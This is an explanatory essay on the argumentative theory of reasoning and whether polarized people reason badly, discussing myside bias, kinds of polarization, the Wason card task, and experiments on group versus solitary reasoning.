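# The argumentative theory of reasoning and whether polarized people reason badly

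## What are reasoning, bias and polarization, and what would count as a defect?

According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, humans evolved the ability to reason mainly because it let them exchange arguments, offering reasons that might convince others and judging the reasons others offered. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out the theory at length in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They were arguing against an older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, that reasoning serves to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions. Since 2017 the theory has also been called "interactionist".

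The theory bears on politics because it offers to explain why people find reasons for their own side far more readily than reasons against it, and why more thinking or talking sometimes leaves their views more extreme. Whether this shows that polarized people reason badly depends a good deal on what "reason", "polarized" and "badly" mean.

### Reasoning and intuitive inference

Psychologists use the word *inference* for any mental process that starts from some information and yields more. Nearly all inference is unconscious, and people reach most of their conclusions without having any reasons in mind. In an example adapted from Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Sarah believes that she should take subway line A. She makes an intuitive inference: line A comes to mind, and she sets off towards it without asking herself why. Her partner Martin tells her to take line B instead, and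 she sees no reason to listen until he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. Sarah is now reasoning, because she has in mind both a conclusion (take line B) and a consideration in its favour, and she judges that the consideration is good enough. Martin was also reasoning when he looked for something to say that would change her mind.

Reasoning in this narrow sense means finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion. The theory treats its two parts, *production* (what Martin did) and *evaluation* (what Sarah did), very differently.

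Reasoning relies on intuition. Sarah simply sees that a broken line is a reason to avoid it, and would struggle to say more. Mercier and Sperber think every argument ultimately rests on such intuitions about what supports what. Reasoning is also not superior to intuition by definition, because a belief nobody has reasoned about may be sound, and people can reason at length towards a false one.

### Why psychologists came to doubt human reasoning

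Much of the doubt goes back to a puzzle that Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the faces showing are E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

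The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule concerns only vowels. The 4 is a tempting wrong choice, since the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it and turning it over cannot expose a violation.

Typically, about 10% of people working alone solve Wason's selection task, though groups that discuss it do far better. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (2021) reports that five of the first 128 students Wason tested solved it, while 46% chose the vowel and the even number and 33% chose the vowel alone. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020), the two groups with the most mathematical training, one of them made up of academics, had success rates of only 39% and 37%.

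Changing the content of the rule helps more. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and compared abstract rules like Wason's with rules about what people may do, such as a rule that only people over 19 may drink beer. To test the beer rule, people have to look for possible offenders, and most see that they should check the beer drinker and the young person. The correct choice made up 64% of answers for rules of this kind and 19% for abstract ones. (Both figures are too high because the researchers counted only the four most common combinations of cards.) So people who fail with letters and numbers can often solve a problem of the same form when it is about under-age drinking.

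In the other famous puzzle, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and you have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05, but most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. If it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Frederick (2005) gave the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half got all three. People fail because they don't check their answer, not because the arithmetic is hard, since nearly everyone who avoids saying "10 cents" says "5 cents". Those who answered 10 cents guessed, on average, that 92% of other people would solve the problem, whereas those who got it right guessed 62%.

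Wason drew strong conclusions about human irrationality from results like these. He was struck by how people defended their mistakes. As Evans and Johnson-Laird recall in their obituary, *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003), some participants in the card task admitted that a card was relevant to the rule and then denied that it mattered. The Oxford philosopher L. J. Cohen attacked this whole line of research in 1981, and Wason replied that the errors were systematic and hard to correct.

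Another defence of ordinary people questions whether strict logic is the right standard. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, use the example of finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick. You know one fact about each of four people: one has eaten tripe, one has not, one feels sick and one feels fine. By strict logic, you should question the tripe-eater and the person who feels fine, the counterparts of E and 7. But few people eat tripe and few feel sick on a given day, so the person who feels fine almost certainly hasn't eaten tripe, and asking them would tell you very little. Asking the sick person is likely to tell you more. Oaksford and Chater calculate how much each question can be expected to reduce your uncertainty, and find that when both properties are rare, the counterpart of the 4 reduces it more than the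 counterpart of the 7. Choosing E and 4 would then be a sensible habit for finding things out in everyday life.

This defence is clever, but it is more persuasive for the tripe example than for the four cards, because there is nothing to sample when a rule covers only those cards. It also doesn't help with the bat-and-ball problem, where 10 cents is wrong by any reasonable standard. But it does show that we need a standard to call reasoning bad, and that critics and defenders may be using different ones.

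### Myside bias

Nickerson (1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. He contrasts weighing the evidence on a question with building a case. Unlike a lawyer, who knowingly builds a case for a client, the biased person builds one for her own belief without noticing.

Mercier prefers the term *myside bias* to *confirmation bias* for the tendency to find reasons for one's own view and against opposing views. It is more accurate because people don't generally try to confirm claims, and they look for counterexamples to claims they dislike. Mercier and Sperber cite a version of the card task by Dawson and colleagues in which the rule stated a stereotype about a group. Participants who belonged to the group, and for whom the stereotype was unflattering, had a motive to prove the rule false. More than half of them chose the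 right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition.

Myside bias is also a tendency, not an inability to think of reasons for the other side. Nickerson describes a study in which people who had listed reasons only for their own side could give reasons for the other side when the researchers asked for them. The bias applies only to reasoning. When Sarah walks to line A without considering what might be wrong with it, she is trusting her memory, as everyone must most of the time, and is not showing myside bias. She would have shown it if she had responded to Martin's news about line A by looking for reasons to distrust it.

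### Three things called polarization

*Attitude polarization* occurs when a single person's view becomes more extreme after she thinks about an issue or reads mixed evidence. In the standard example, published in 1979, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, one finding that it does and one finding that it does not. A supporter has polarized in this sense if she finds so many faults in the unwelcome study that she ends up favoring the death penalty more strongly.

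*Group polarization* occurs when discussion among like-minded people strengthens the view they already share. Suppose twelve jurors all lean towards a guilty verdict. Each mentions a reason that some of the others had not thought of, nobody has cause to challenge these reasons, and the jurors end the discussion more confident that the defendant is guilty.

*Political polarization* is a growing distance between parties or camps. In *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, Westfall describes a population in which people who modestly favour stricter gun laws come to favour them strongly, while modest opponents come to oppose them strongly. Westfall points out that people may either grow more confident in the view they already held or adopt a more radical one, such as moving from a ban on handguns to a ban on all guns. Camps can also come to dislike each other more while their opinions do not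 change.

Evidence of one kind of polarization is not automatically evidence of another. Suppose two parties of 100 members are each split evenly over gun laws, and over ten years the 50 opponents in one party switch parties with the 50 supporters in the other. The parties now disagree completely, though nobody has changed their mind about guns. If instead nobody switches and all 200 members become more extreme in their existing views by the same amount, everyone has polarized but each party's average opinion is unchanged. The behavior of a lone reader in a laboratory is also a poor guide to that of jurors, because the reader has the opposing case in front of her and the jurors never hear it. Applying either finding to a divided electorate requires further evidence that many people's views have hardened, that they have hardened on opposite sides, and that arguments caused it.

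### Four things "defective" might mean

Someone who calls the reasoning of polarized people defective may have any of four complaints in mind.

One way reasoning could be defective is by failing at what it evolved to do, as a heart fails when it does not pump. A trait's *function*, in the biological sense, is the effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. People can both run and walk on their feet, but feet are better built for walking, which Mercier and Sperber take as strong evidence that walking is their main function. Judging reasoning defective in this sense therefore requires a view of its function.

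Another possible defect is that a person's beliefs go beyond her evidence. This is a failure of *epistemic rationality*, which means holding and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. Westfall counts a belief as rational, roughly, when the person's evidence supports it and she holds it on that basis, and treats how well she gathers and checks evidence as a separate matter. A man who reads only one newspaper may believe exactly what its reports support and still have informed himself badly.

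The complaint may instead be that the reasoning doesn't serve the person's own goals, which is a failure of *practical rationality*. Labinaz (2014) notes in *Reasoning, Argumentation and Rationality* that psychologists have traditionally thought reasoning helps people both form true beliefs and get what they want. These two functions may conflict when a person wants something other than the truth.

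Finally, the result may be bad for the group or for society, whether or not anyone is at fault. Westfall warns against judging a group by its members, since each can do the best their circumstances allow and still leave the group worse informed. Mercier and Sperber give examples of such harm, including the Bay of Pigs invasion, which some psychologists blame on "groupthink", the failure of a like-minded group to criticize its own plans. They also think one-sided people can form a well-informed group if they disagree with each other and share an interest in the truth.

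Nora, an imaginary partisan, canvasses for a party that wants stricter gun laws, which she mildly favours. A friend sends her two studies of a handgun ban, one finding that it reduced killings and the other that it made no difference. She spends an evening on the study that found no difference and discovers that the researchers compared towns that differed in a dozen other ways. The other study has the same fault, but she reads only its summary. By the weekend she is certain that the ban works, and she has a ready reply for any voter who brings up the study she criticised. Her party branch is delighted and nominates her for the town council.

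Whether her reasoning malfunctioned depends on what reasoning is for. If Mercier and Sperber are right about its function, it did not malfunction, because she came up with a good argument for a claim that others were going to challenge. If reasoning exists to correct the reasoner's own errors, it failed, because it left her with a new mistake.

Nora's belief does seem stronger than her evidence supports. Two studies with the same flaw should have left her view roughly unchanged. Philosophers disagree about how much an unnoticed flaw counts against a reader. But Nora barely looked for flaws, and even Westfall, who defends many polarized believers, allows that shallow reading may not be enough to justify a belief.

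She has achieved two of her goals, persuading voters and standing well with her branch. But if her main goal is fewer shootings, and the ban does not work, she is campaigning hard for a law that will not achieve it.

The effect on the town depends on people other than Nora. Suppose the rival party has a canvasser who spent his evening taking apart the study she skimmed. If the two debate in front of the council, both faults come to light. If they never meet, each branch hears half of the criticism and the town ends up with two confident camps.

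Nora's colleague Paul spent an hour on each study, found the fault in each, and still mildly favours the ban. His belief is no stronger than his evidence supports. But he has little to tell voters when he canvasses, so if he was hoping to win the council seat, reading the studies carefully did not help him.

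## What does the argumentative theory say reasoning is for?

Nora's reasoning about the two gun studies malfunctioned only if it failed to do what reasoning evolved to do. To work out what that is, Mercier and Sperber first ask how people come to believe each other at all.

### Why listeners need reasons

Communication lasts only if it generally benefits both speakers and listeners, because otherwise one side would stop taking part. Yet speakers can often gain by misleading people. Some signals avoid this problem because a dishonest sender cannot produce them. A weak stag, for example, cannot grow big antlers. Speech offers few such guarantees. Saying "I am not mute" aloud proves that it is true, but a hunter who reports deer beyond the ridge sounds the same whether or not there are any.

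Listeners therefore have to check what others tell them. Mercier and Sperber call these checks *epistemic vigilance*, a term from an article by Sperber and several colleagues (2010), who see the main danger as dishonesty, not ignorance. Other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly, so others sometimes do best by deceiving us.

Listeners check whether a speaker knows what she is talking about and means well. Children of three already favour competent informants, and between three and six they learn to distrust malicious ones. Listeners also check whether the message fits with what they already believe. If a friend tells you that the bridge you crossed this morning fell down last week, you must either trust your friend less or doubt your memory. Nobody could ever correct you if you rejected every message that clashed with your beliefs. So if you trust the speaker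 enough, you will often do better to accept the message and revise your beliefs.

Sometimes a speaker has something true and useful to say, but the listener doesn't trust her enough to accept it, and both of them lose. She can try to raise his trust, perhaps by mentioning that she is a doctor if the subject is health. If she has no such credentials, she can give him an argument. She starts from things he already believes and shows him that keeping those beliefs while rejecting her claim would be less coherent than accepting it. He can then judge for himself whether her conclusion follows, instead of taking her word for it.

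Once speakers argue, listeners need to tell good arguments from bad ones. They would be easy to exploit if they accepted every argument, and would miss much valuable information if they ignored them all. As listeners become better judges, speakers need better arguments, and Mercier and Sperber suggest that in some cultures this has led to a kind of arms race. Reasoning therefore helps speakers persuade and helps listeners find out what is true.

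In the argumentative theory, reasoning benefits individuals. In *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, Boyd (2018) asked Mercier and Sperber why they rejected any link with group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps whole groups outcompete others. They replied that if human cooperation had evolved that way, group members would have much the same interests, could trust each other, and would not need an effortful way to convince reluctant listeners. *The enduring enigma of reason*, a response to their 2017 book, disputes their claim that reason must have evolved to benefit individuals.

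This shows how reasoning could have evolved, but not that it did evolve that way. Mercier and Sperber admit that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence of prehistoric arguments. They point to anthropologists who have repeatedly seen people arguing in small traditional societies, but mostly rest their case on how reasoning works today.

### Reasoning as a kind of intuition

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast, effortless and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and is supposed to correct System 1's mistakes. They place reasoning in System 2, but Mercier and Sperber classify it as a kind of intuition.

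People use many specialised mechanisms to reach conclusions, without being aware of how they work. You can recognise a friend's face, or guess from it that she is annoyed, without being able to explain how. Some of these mechanisms deal with thoughts and words, such as those for working out what another person believes or what a speaker means. In this account, reasoning is another such mechanism, and it deals with reasons. Given a claim and a consideration in its favour, it produces an intuition about how well the consideration supports the claim.

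Most people see at once that Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is a good argument, but philosophers still disagree about why. *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Mercier, 2012) gives a more everyday example. If your milk smells bad, you know without thinking that you shouldn't drink it. When someone tells you not to drink the milk because it smells bad, you use the same intuition to see that this is a good reason.

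Reasoning seems much more general than recognising a face because there can be reasons for anything, so a mechanism that deals only with reasons can still be useful on any topic. It also seems more deliberate because people consciously decide to accept a conclusion or link several steps into a long argument, but they rely on intuition to judge each step. If this is right, the mind has no separate system for catching bad intuitions, and we should be less surprised that most people who think about the bat-and-ball problem stay with their first answer of 10 cents.

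### Sarah and Martin choose an apartment

Mercier illustrates the theory's predictions with Sarah and Martin, the couple who disagreed about the subway, who are now choosing an apartment. Sarah prefers one in Soho, and Martin one in Brooklyn. Since she probably won't give way just because he says so, he has to offer arguments, such as the lower rent and his shorter commute. She can answer that her own commute would be longer and that the Soho apartment is bigger.

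Martin's arguments are one-sided because he wants Sarah to choose Brooklyn, and listing the attractions of Soho wouldn't help his case. The theory predicts this myside bias when people produce arguments to convince someone.

He also makes little effort. He mentions his commute without considering what she might say about hers. When she raises it, he points out that she goes to work only twice a week and he goes every day. He could have prepared this reply, but she might have objected that she has had the longer commute for years, that the new one would take her through rough neighbourhoods, or that she would travel at rush hour. It is easier to wait and see which objection she makes. Mercier calls this laziness and thinks it is a sensible way to argue with someone who can answer back.

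Sarah should treat Martin's arguments very differently from her own. She should be demanding, because a poor argument could lead her to choose the wrong apartment. She should also be objective enough to recognise a good argument for Brooklyn even though she would prefer Soho, or she would gain nothing by listening. But she need not give in, as she may accept that his shorter commute counts in favour of Brooklyn and still think the extra space in Soho matters more.

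If people are biased when they produce arguments but fair when they judge them, they should reason best when they spend plenty of time judging other people's arguments. They do this when they talk to people who disagree but are willing to change their minds. Group experiments on problems with a provable answer fit this prediction, since one member with the right answer can usually convince the rest.

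In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe objects that one-sidedness is a poor way to persuade. In his experiments, readers were more convinced by essays that mentioned and rebutted the other side than by essays that ignored it. This is a real problem for the claim that the myside bias helps people convince others. The most likely answer is that essays are unusual arguments because the reader can't interrupt. In conversation, speakers hear an objection as soon as the listener raises it, so they lose little by not anticipating it. But this answer doesn't help with speeches or newspaper columns, where one-sided arguments may be both biased and ineffective.

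### Justifying oneself

In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber add a second social function. People also give reasons to justify what they have done, and others use these reasons to decide what to expect of them and whether to trust them.

These reasons need not be the real causes of what people did. Suppose Martin refuses to lend a friend money and says he never lends to friends, when really he was just in a bad mood. He has still told his friend something useful, because he has committed himself to a rule. If he lends money to another friend a week later, the first friend can fairly complain. In a passage that Boyd quotes, Mercier and Sperber write that this commitment matters much more to an audience than whether the speaker described his motives accurately.

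Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, finds it hard to see how anyone could benefit from advertising motives that may be invented, or decide whom to trust on the basis of them. He thinks that saying people give reasons to manage their reputations is like saying we sleep to rest, because it doesn't tell us what the evolutionary benefit is. The idea of commitment does supply a benefit, since Martin's friend learns how Martin is likely to behave and Martin gains by seeming predictable. But this works only if people remember what he said and hold him to it. If they don't, he can give any reason he likes without consequence, and his friend would be foolish to rely on it.

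The theory's claims about how reasoning works have also become bolder. Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, quotes an earlier paper in which Mercier and Sperber described reasoning as costly, fairly slow and effortful, and in need of practice. Mercier (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Reasoning and Argumentation*, presents the "interactionist theory" as the claim that reasoning is another System 1 mechanism. On this view, its function is to find and evaluate reasons in a social context, which it does well, quickly and largely unconsciously. It does anything else quite poorly.

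This goes further than the 2011 article, which claimed only that argument was the *main* function of reasoning. The newer version is simpler and easier to prove wrong, because evidence that people reason well on their own about some kinds of problem would count against it.

### Did reasoning evolve for private thought?

Several of the 2011 commentators agreed that reasoning began with argument but thought that people had since put it to other uses. Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who had worked with Wason, suggested that people now use it to think about the future. When past experience is little help with a new problem, they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. He noted that since 1945 politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons against their enemies, presumably because they could foresee the result.

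Mercier and Sperber reply that looking ahead depends on imagination and simulation, and that it isn't clear what reasoning adds. This is partly a matter of definition. A president who pictures a ruined city is using his imagination, but if he thinks "we shouldn't strike, because they would strike back", he has a conclusion and a reason for it, which is reasoning by Mercier and Sperber's own definition. So Evans's example still shows that private reasoning can be valuable, though not that reasoning evolved for that purpose.

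The philosopher Keith Frankish proposed that people reason alone partly to defend their opinions against their own future selves. Constantly changing your mind is tiring and makes it hard to plan, so you might benefit from having arguments ready for when you start to waver. This would explain why people are biased even in private. Mercier and Sperber answer that if weak resolve had been a problem, natural selection would probably have strengthened people's resolve directly. That isn't very convincing, since evolution often produces roundabout solutions. They also argue, more convincingly, that the habit of bolstering one's own beliefs probably does more harm than good.

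Drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran proposed an alternative in which private reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves. Its form comes from dialogue, but its function is to think things through. They also saw a tension in the argumentative theory. If reasoning is for persuading people, a discussion should make everyone better at defending what they already think, yet Mercier and Sperber themselves cite evidence that people in groups often change their minds and find the right answer.

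Mercier and Sperber say the misunderstanding they are most eager to correct is that reasoning is only for persuasion. Speakers want to persuade, but listeners want the truth, and speakers would have no use for arguments if listeners couldn't recognise good ones. Groups reason well because each member is a listener most of the time. Mercier and Sperber also ask why reasoning would take the form of an inner dialogue if it were a tool for private thought. Computer scientists who write reasoning programs don't usually give them two sides that argue with each other.

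Mercier and Sperber concede that private reasoning may have been useful enough to be one function of reasoning, though not the main one. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran concede that someone trying to think something through has no good reason to prefer evidence that confirms her hunch, so the myside bias fits the argumentative theory better than their own.

Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, offer a compromise. They suggest that the function of reasoning is to improve each person's own beliefs and decisions, but that it evolved to do so in groups, much as wolves hunt in packs but each wolf hunts to feed itself and its young. Other people help by sharing the work of finding arguments and by catching mistakes that are hard to spot in your own reasoning. A small slip early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a wildly wrong conclusion.

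Experiments can't easily distinguish this account from Mercier and Sperber's, because both imply that people reason better together than alone. Wald and Smith argue that early humans would often have needed reasoning for the purpose they propose, and rarely for the one Mercier and Sperber propose. That is hard to check. Mercier and Sperber think that most arguments are about small local matters, such as who forgot to close the door or whether to walk or take the bus, and such disagreements were presumably common in any human group. The dispute matters little for Nora's case, because on either account she was reasoning without the other people she needed to reason well.

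### Did it evolve for showing off?

Jean-Louis Dessalles, another of the 2011 commentators, thought that Mercier and Sperber had not explained what speakers gain from improving other people's beliefs. He proposed that they gain status. People who expose a lie or an inconsistency show that they are hard to fool, and people who can defend themselves against such a charge regain status. He thought this explained why so many conversations are about trivial things. It would also explain why academics enjoy finding fault with each other's articles, which he doubted they would do so readily if the journal left out the critics' names.

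Mercier and Sperber reply that speakers argue for whatever it suits them to have their listeners believe, not as a favour to others. They agree that people sometimes argue to show off, but people also run and fight to show off, and running and fighting evolved for other reasons. If reasoning had evolved for display, they add, people would look for impressive arguments, but people use the first half-decent one that comes to mind.

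Mercier and Sperber (2019) make a similar point about loyalty in *Replies to Critics*. People can use reasons to show which side they are on, but they can do the same with a plain statement of opinion or a political badge. Reasons aren't especially suited to this use, so reasoning probably didn't evolve for it.

Speakers' laziness counts against the idea that reasoning is for display, but it also creates a difficulty for the argumentative theory. Santibáñez Yáñez asks how reasoning can serve the truth if speakers make so little effort and audiences usually accept merely decent arguments. Mercier and Sperber answer that speakers can leave quality control to the audience. If an easy argument works, the speaker doesn't need a better one, and if it fails, the listener will usually explain what is wrong with it. This is a good answer as long as the listener is inclined to object, but nobody in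 Nora's party branch is.

### Who gains from the myside bias?

Dogramaci questions the evidence that Mercier and Sperber rely on most. He grants that it would be useful to make other people believe whatever suits you. But as he understands the myside bias, it makes you defend whatever you already believe, and it isn't obvious why spreading your own beliefs would benefit you. For example, if you know where to find good food, convincing other people that it's there may leave less for you.

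He then considers the possible cases. Suppose you and I have the same evidence but disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. You are as likely to be wrong as I am, so on average I gain nothing by persuading you. If I have better evidence than you and know it, I should tell you what it is. If I have better evidence and don't know it, a habit of defending my own view might help us, but the same habit would do as much harm whenever my evidence was worse.

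Mercier, replying to a draft, suggested that people do best to start by assuming their own beliefs are true and let their listeners sort the true ones from the false. Dogramaci still asked why this would work better than yielding more readily when someone disagrees. Mercier and Sperber's fuller answer is that one-sided advocates can divide the work of finding arguments.

Dogramaci's objection is strongest for questions like tomorrow's weather, where nobody cares who wins. It is much weaker for the apartment, because Martin will have to make the commute and so gains by persuading Sarah even if they both know the same facts. Some of Wolfe's findings also suggest that the bias doesn't depend entirely on belief. When he assigned people a side to argue for, they were just as one-sided in defending a view they rejected as in defending their own, as we would expect if people are biased towards whatever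 they have to defend. But on tasks that didn't involve arguing, Wolfe found that people with stronger opinions were more biased, which is closer to Dogramaci's picture.

Dogramaci also asks why humans didn't evolve to reason well alone as well as together, since prehistoric hunters must sometimes have been on their own and needed to think without bias. This may be partly because intuition handles most such situations without any reasoning. Another possible reason is similar to Wald and Smith's point about wolves. A wolf that could bring down an elk by itself would not have to share it, but the necessary size and strength may be out of reach or bring too many other disadvantages. Nobody has shown that the same is true of solitary reasoning, so Dogramaci is right that the explanation is incomplete.

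### What would refute the theory?

Mercier and Sperber say we should reject their hypothesis if reasoning doesn't have the strengths and weaknesses they predict, and all the more if its main features fit some other function better. For instance, it would count heavily against the theory if people were generally bad at arguing, if they looked for faults in their own views as readily as for support, or if they judged other people's arguments with as much bias as they show in producing their own.

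Mercier points out that the fact that groups reason well does little to distinguish his theory from the older view that reasoning is for private thought, since reasoning could serve that purpose and also work well in groups. The better evidence is that people reason badly alone, and that reasoning sometimes leads them to choose what is easy to justify over what is good.

In one experiment, participants could have a small heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents or a larger, cockroach-shaped one worth two dollars. More than half thought they would enjoy the heart more, yet 68% chose the cockroach. Mercier and Sperber think people chose it because size and price are easy to defend as reasons, while disgust seems irrational. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran doubt that the choice was a mistake from an evolutionary point of view, since someone who got over their disgust and took the larger piece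 of food would have been better fed. Other experiments, which are harder to explain away, found that people rely more on reasons when they know their decisions will become public, as one would expect if reasoning is meant for an audience.

The psychologist Wim De Neys gave some evidence against the theory. When intuition and logic conflict, people working alone take longer to answer, and brain areas that detect conflict become active even in those who get the answer wrong. He concludes that people try to be logical even when they have no one to argue with. They do seem to notice that something is wrong, but they still give the wrong answer, and the older view has trouble explaining why they don't correct it.

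The prediction about listeners is harder to test, because people may reject a good argument for reasons unrelated to how they judge it. Mercier suggests that they may not want to look as if they are often wrong or keep changing sides. In *Replies to Critics*, he and Sperber describe a party member who loudly rejects an argument against the party's platform while privately worrying that it is right. This is plausible, but it also gives the theory's defenders an easy excuse whenever listeners are stubborn. A fair test has to measure how good people think an argument is, not only whether they accept its conclusion.

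## Do people judge other people's arguments better than their own?

Mercier and Sperber expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, but demanding and fair when they listen to them. Researchers have mostly tested this with puzzles that have a right answer, so they can tell whether someone who changed her mind was right to do so.

### Solving puzzles together

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a version of Wason's card task to 143 American undergraduates, some working alone and the rest in 20 small groups. Only 9% of those working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in six studies (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*) to estimate how well individuals and groups do on the task. Participants, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

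Groups could do better with little help from arguments, because people who are right tend to be more confident, and a group that follows its most confident member will often get the right answer. An experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems, suggested that people do follow the more confident partner. When that partner was right, all 24 pairs gave her answer, and when she was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did.

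Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate the two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). To remove every sign of confidence, they first had 42 students in Paris solve the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, and after each problem read a short printed argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for the wrong one.

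The researchers then gave 215 people online a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

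Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument like this one, and nearly all of those who switched could then explain the solution. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle switched to the wrong answer. About a third of the people who were wrong said they were as sure of their answer as of anything, but those who were surer were at least as likely to switch as those who were less sure.

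To check whether the argument had convinced people merely by sounding clever, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The answer to this version can't be determined, and the same argument fails. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it.

In a third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The success rate rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which at least one student had already solved it reached the right answer, and in five of them a single student persuaded all the others. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers left out one group that disagreed with the official answer because a widower might be neither married nor unmarried. Many students had understood the solution rather than just gone along with it,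 since 31 of the 55 in successful groups then solved two new puzzles, one of which needed the opposite answer.

This is good evidence that people can recognise a sound argument, at least if it is short and conclusive. But in both experiments with printed arguments, more than half of the people who were wrong didn't change their minds. Discussion worked better, probably because people who don't follow an argument can ask about it.

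Success in groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can succeed without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the card task with competitive auctions. People improved as much as they did in ordinary groups, and the researchers attributed this to feedback about winnings and the pooling of information. The printed arguments therefore support the theory better than the famous card-task result does.

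### Rejecting your own argument

The experiments with groups can't show directly that people are harder on other people's arguments than on their own, because the other people's arguments may have been better. A direct test would have someone judge the same argument twice, once as her own and once as a stranger's.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues did this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) using choice blindness, in which researchers secretly alter the record of a participant's choice and many participants don't notice. In earlier experiments, researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, and more than half of those people often missed the change and went on to defend the opposite of what they had said.

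In the new experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. A problem might ask what follows about the fruit in a shop if none of its apples are organic. (Some of the fruit is not organic, but many people conclude that none of it is.) The participants then saw all five problems again. Each time, the researchers reminded them of their own answer, showed them a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant, and let them change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given an answer they had not given, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

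Among people who didn't notice the swap, 56% rejected their own argument. Those who had argued for a wrong answer rejected it more often (66%) than those who had argued for the right answer (41%).

People usually quote the 56% figure, but it is hard to interpret. Those who rejected the argument kept what seemed to be their original answer, and some may have done so out of reluctance to change. The gap between 66% and 41% is more informative, since that reluctance would affect good and bad arguments alike.

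A second experiment, with 174 people, added an opening stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer as they wrote. Among the people who later missed the swap, 20% of those with a wrong answer changed it while writing, as did 24% of those with the right answer, so writing an argument did not help them spot their mistakes. A few minutes later, when their own arguments seemed to come from someone else, they rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

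About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, and the researchers excluded them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine report on the study, points out that these people tended to be the better reasoners, and that the rest may not have been paying much attention. This may limit whom the result applies to, but inattention doesn't explain the result, because inattentive people would have no reason to reject bad arguments more often than good ones. Many of the excluded people may also have missed the swap, since only about a third of them in the first experiment could say which problem the researchers had altered.

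The asymmetry is real, but listeners still accepted about a third of their own bad arguments and rejected about four in ten of their good ones.

The asymmetry also differs slightly from the one in this section's title. When the researchers made the swap, they changed both who seemed to have written the argument and whether the participant agreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think people examine arguments closely when they disagree with the conclusion and accept them with little scrutiny when they agree, no matter who came up with them. This is a problem for Nora, the canvasser who picked apart only the unwelcome study of gun laws. The other members of her branch agree with her, so they will probably be no harder on her arguments than she is.

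### Japan, Guatemala and children

If reasoning evolved for argument, people everywhere should show the same strengths and weaknesses. Japan is a useful test because some scholars think East Asian cultures discourage open disagreement. When Mercier and three colleagues gave the card task to Japanese participants, 20% solved it alone and 63% in groups, as Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) report in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*. Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018) also found that discussion improved reasoning, in *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*.

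Culture may still affect how people behave during a discussion. In the first Japanese study, participants also estimated the weights of animals, alone and with a partner. Talking improved their estimates, but only when they later gave a final answer on their own. The researchers suggest that people had given way to their partners to keep harmony, even when they knew this didn't improve the answer.

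The pattern also appears in a traditional society, which matters because the students in Japan and Europe have all had years of schooling. In *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, Castelain, Girotto and colleagues (2016) tested indigenous Maya in Guatemala. The participants showed myside bias when they reasoned alone, did better in groups, and found arguments for the right answer more convincing than arguments for a wrong one.

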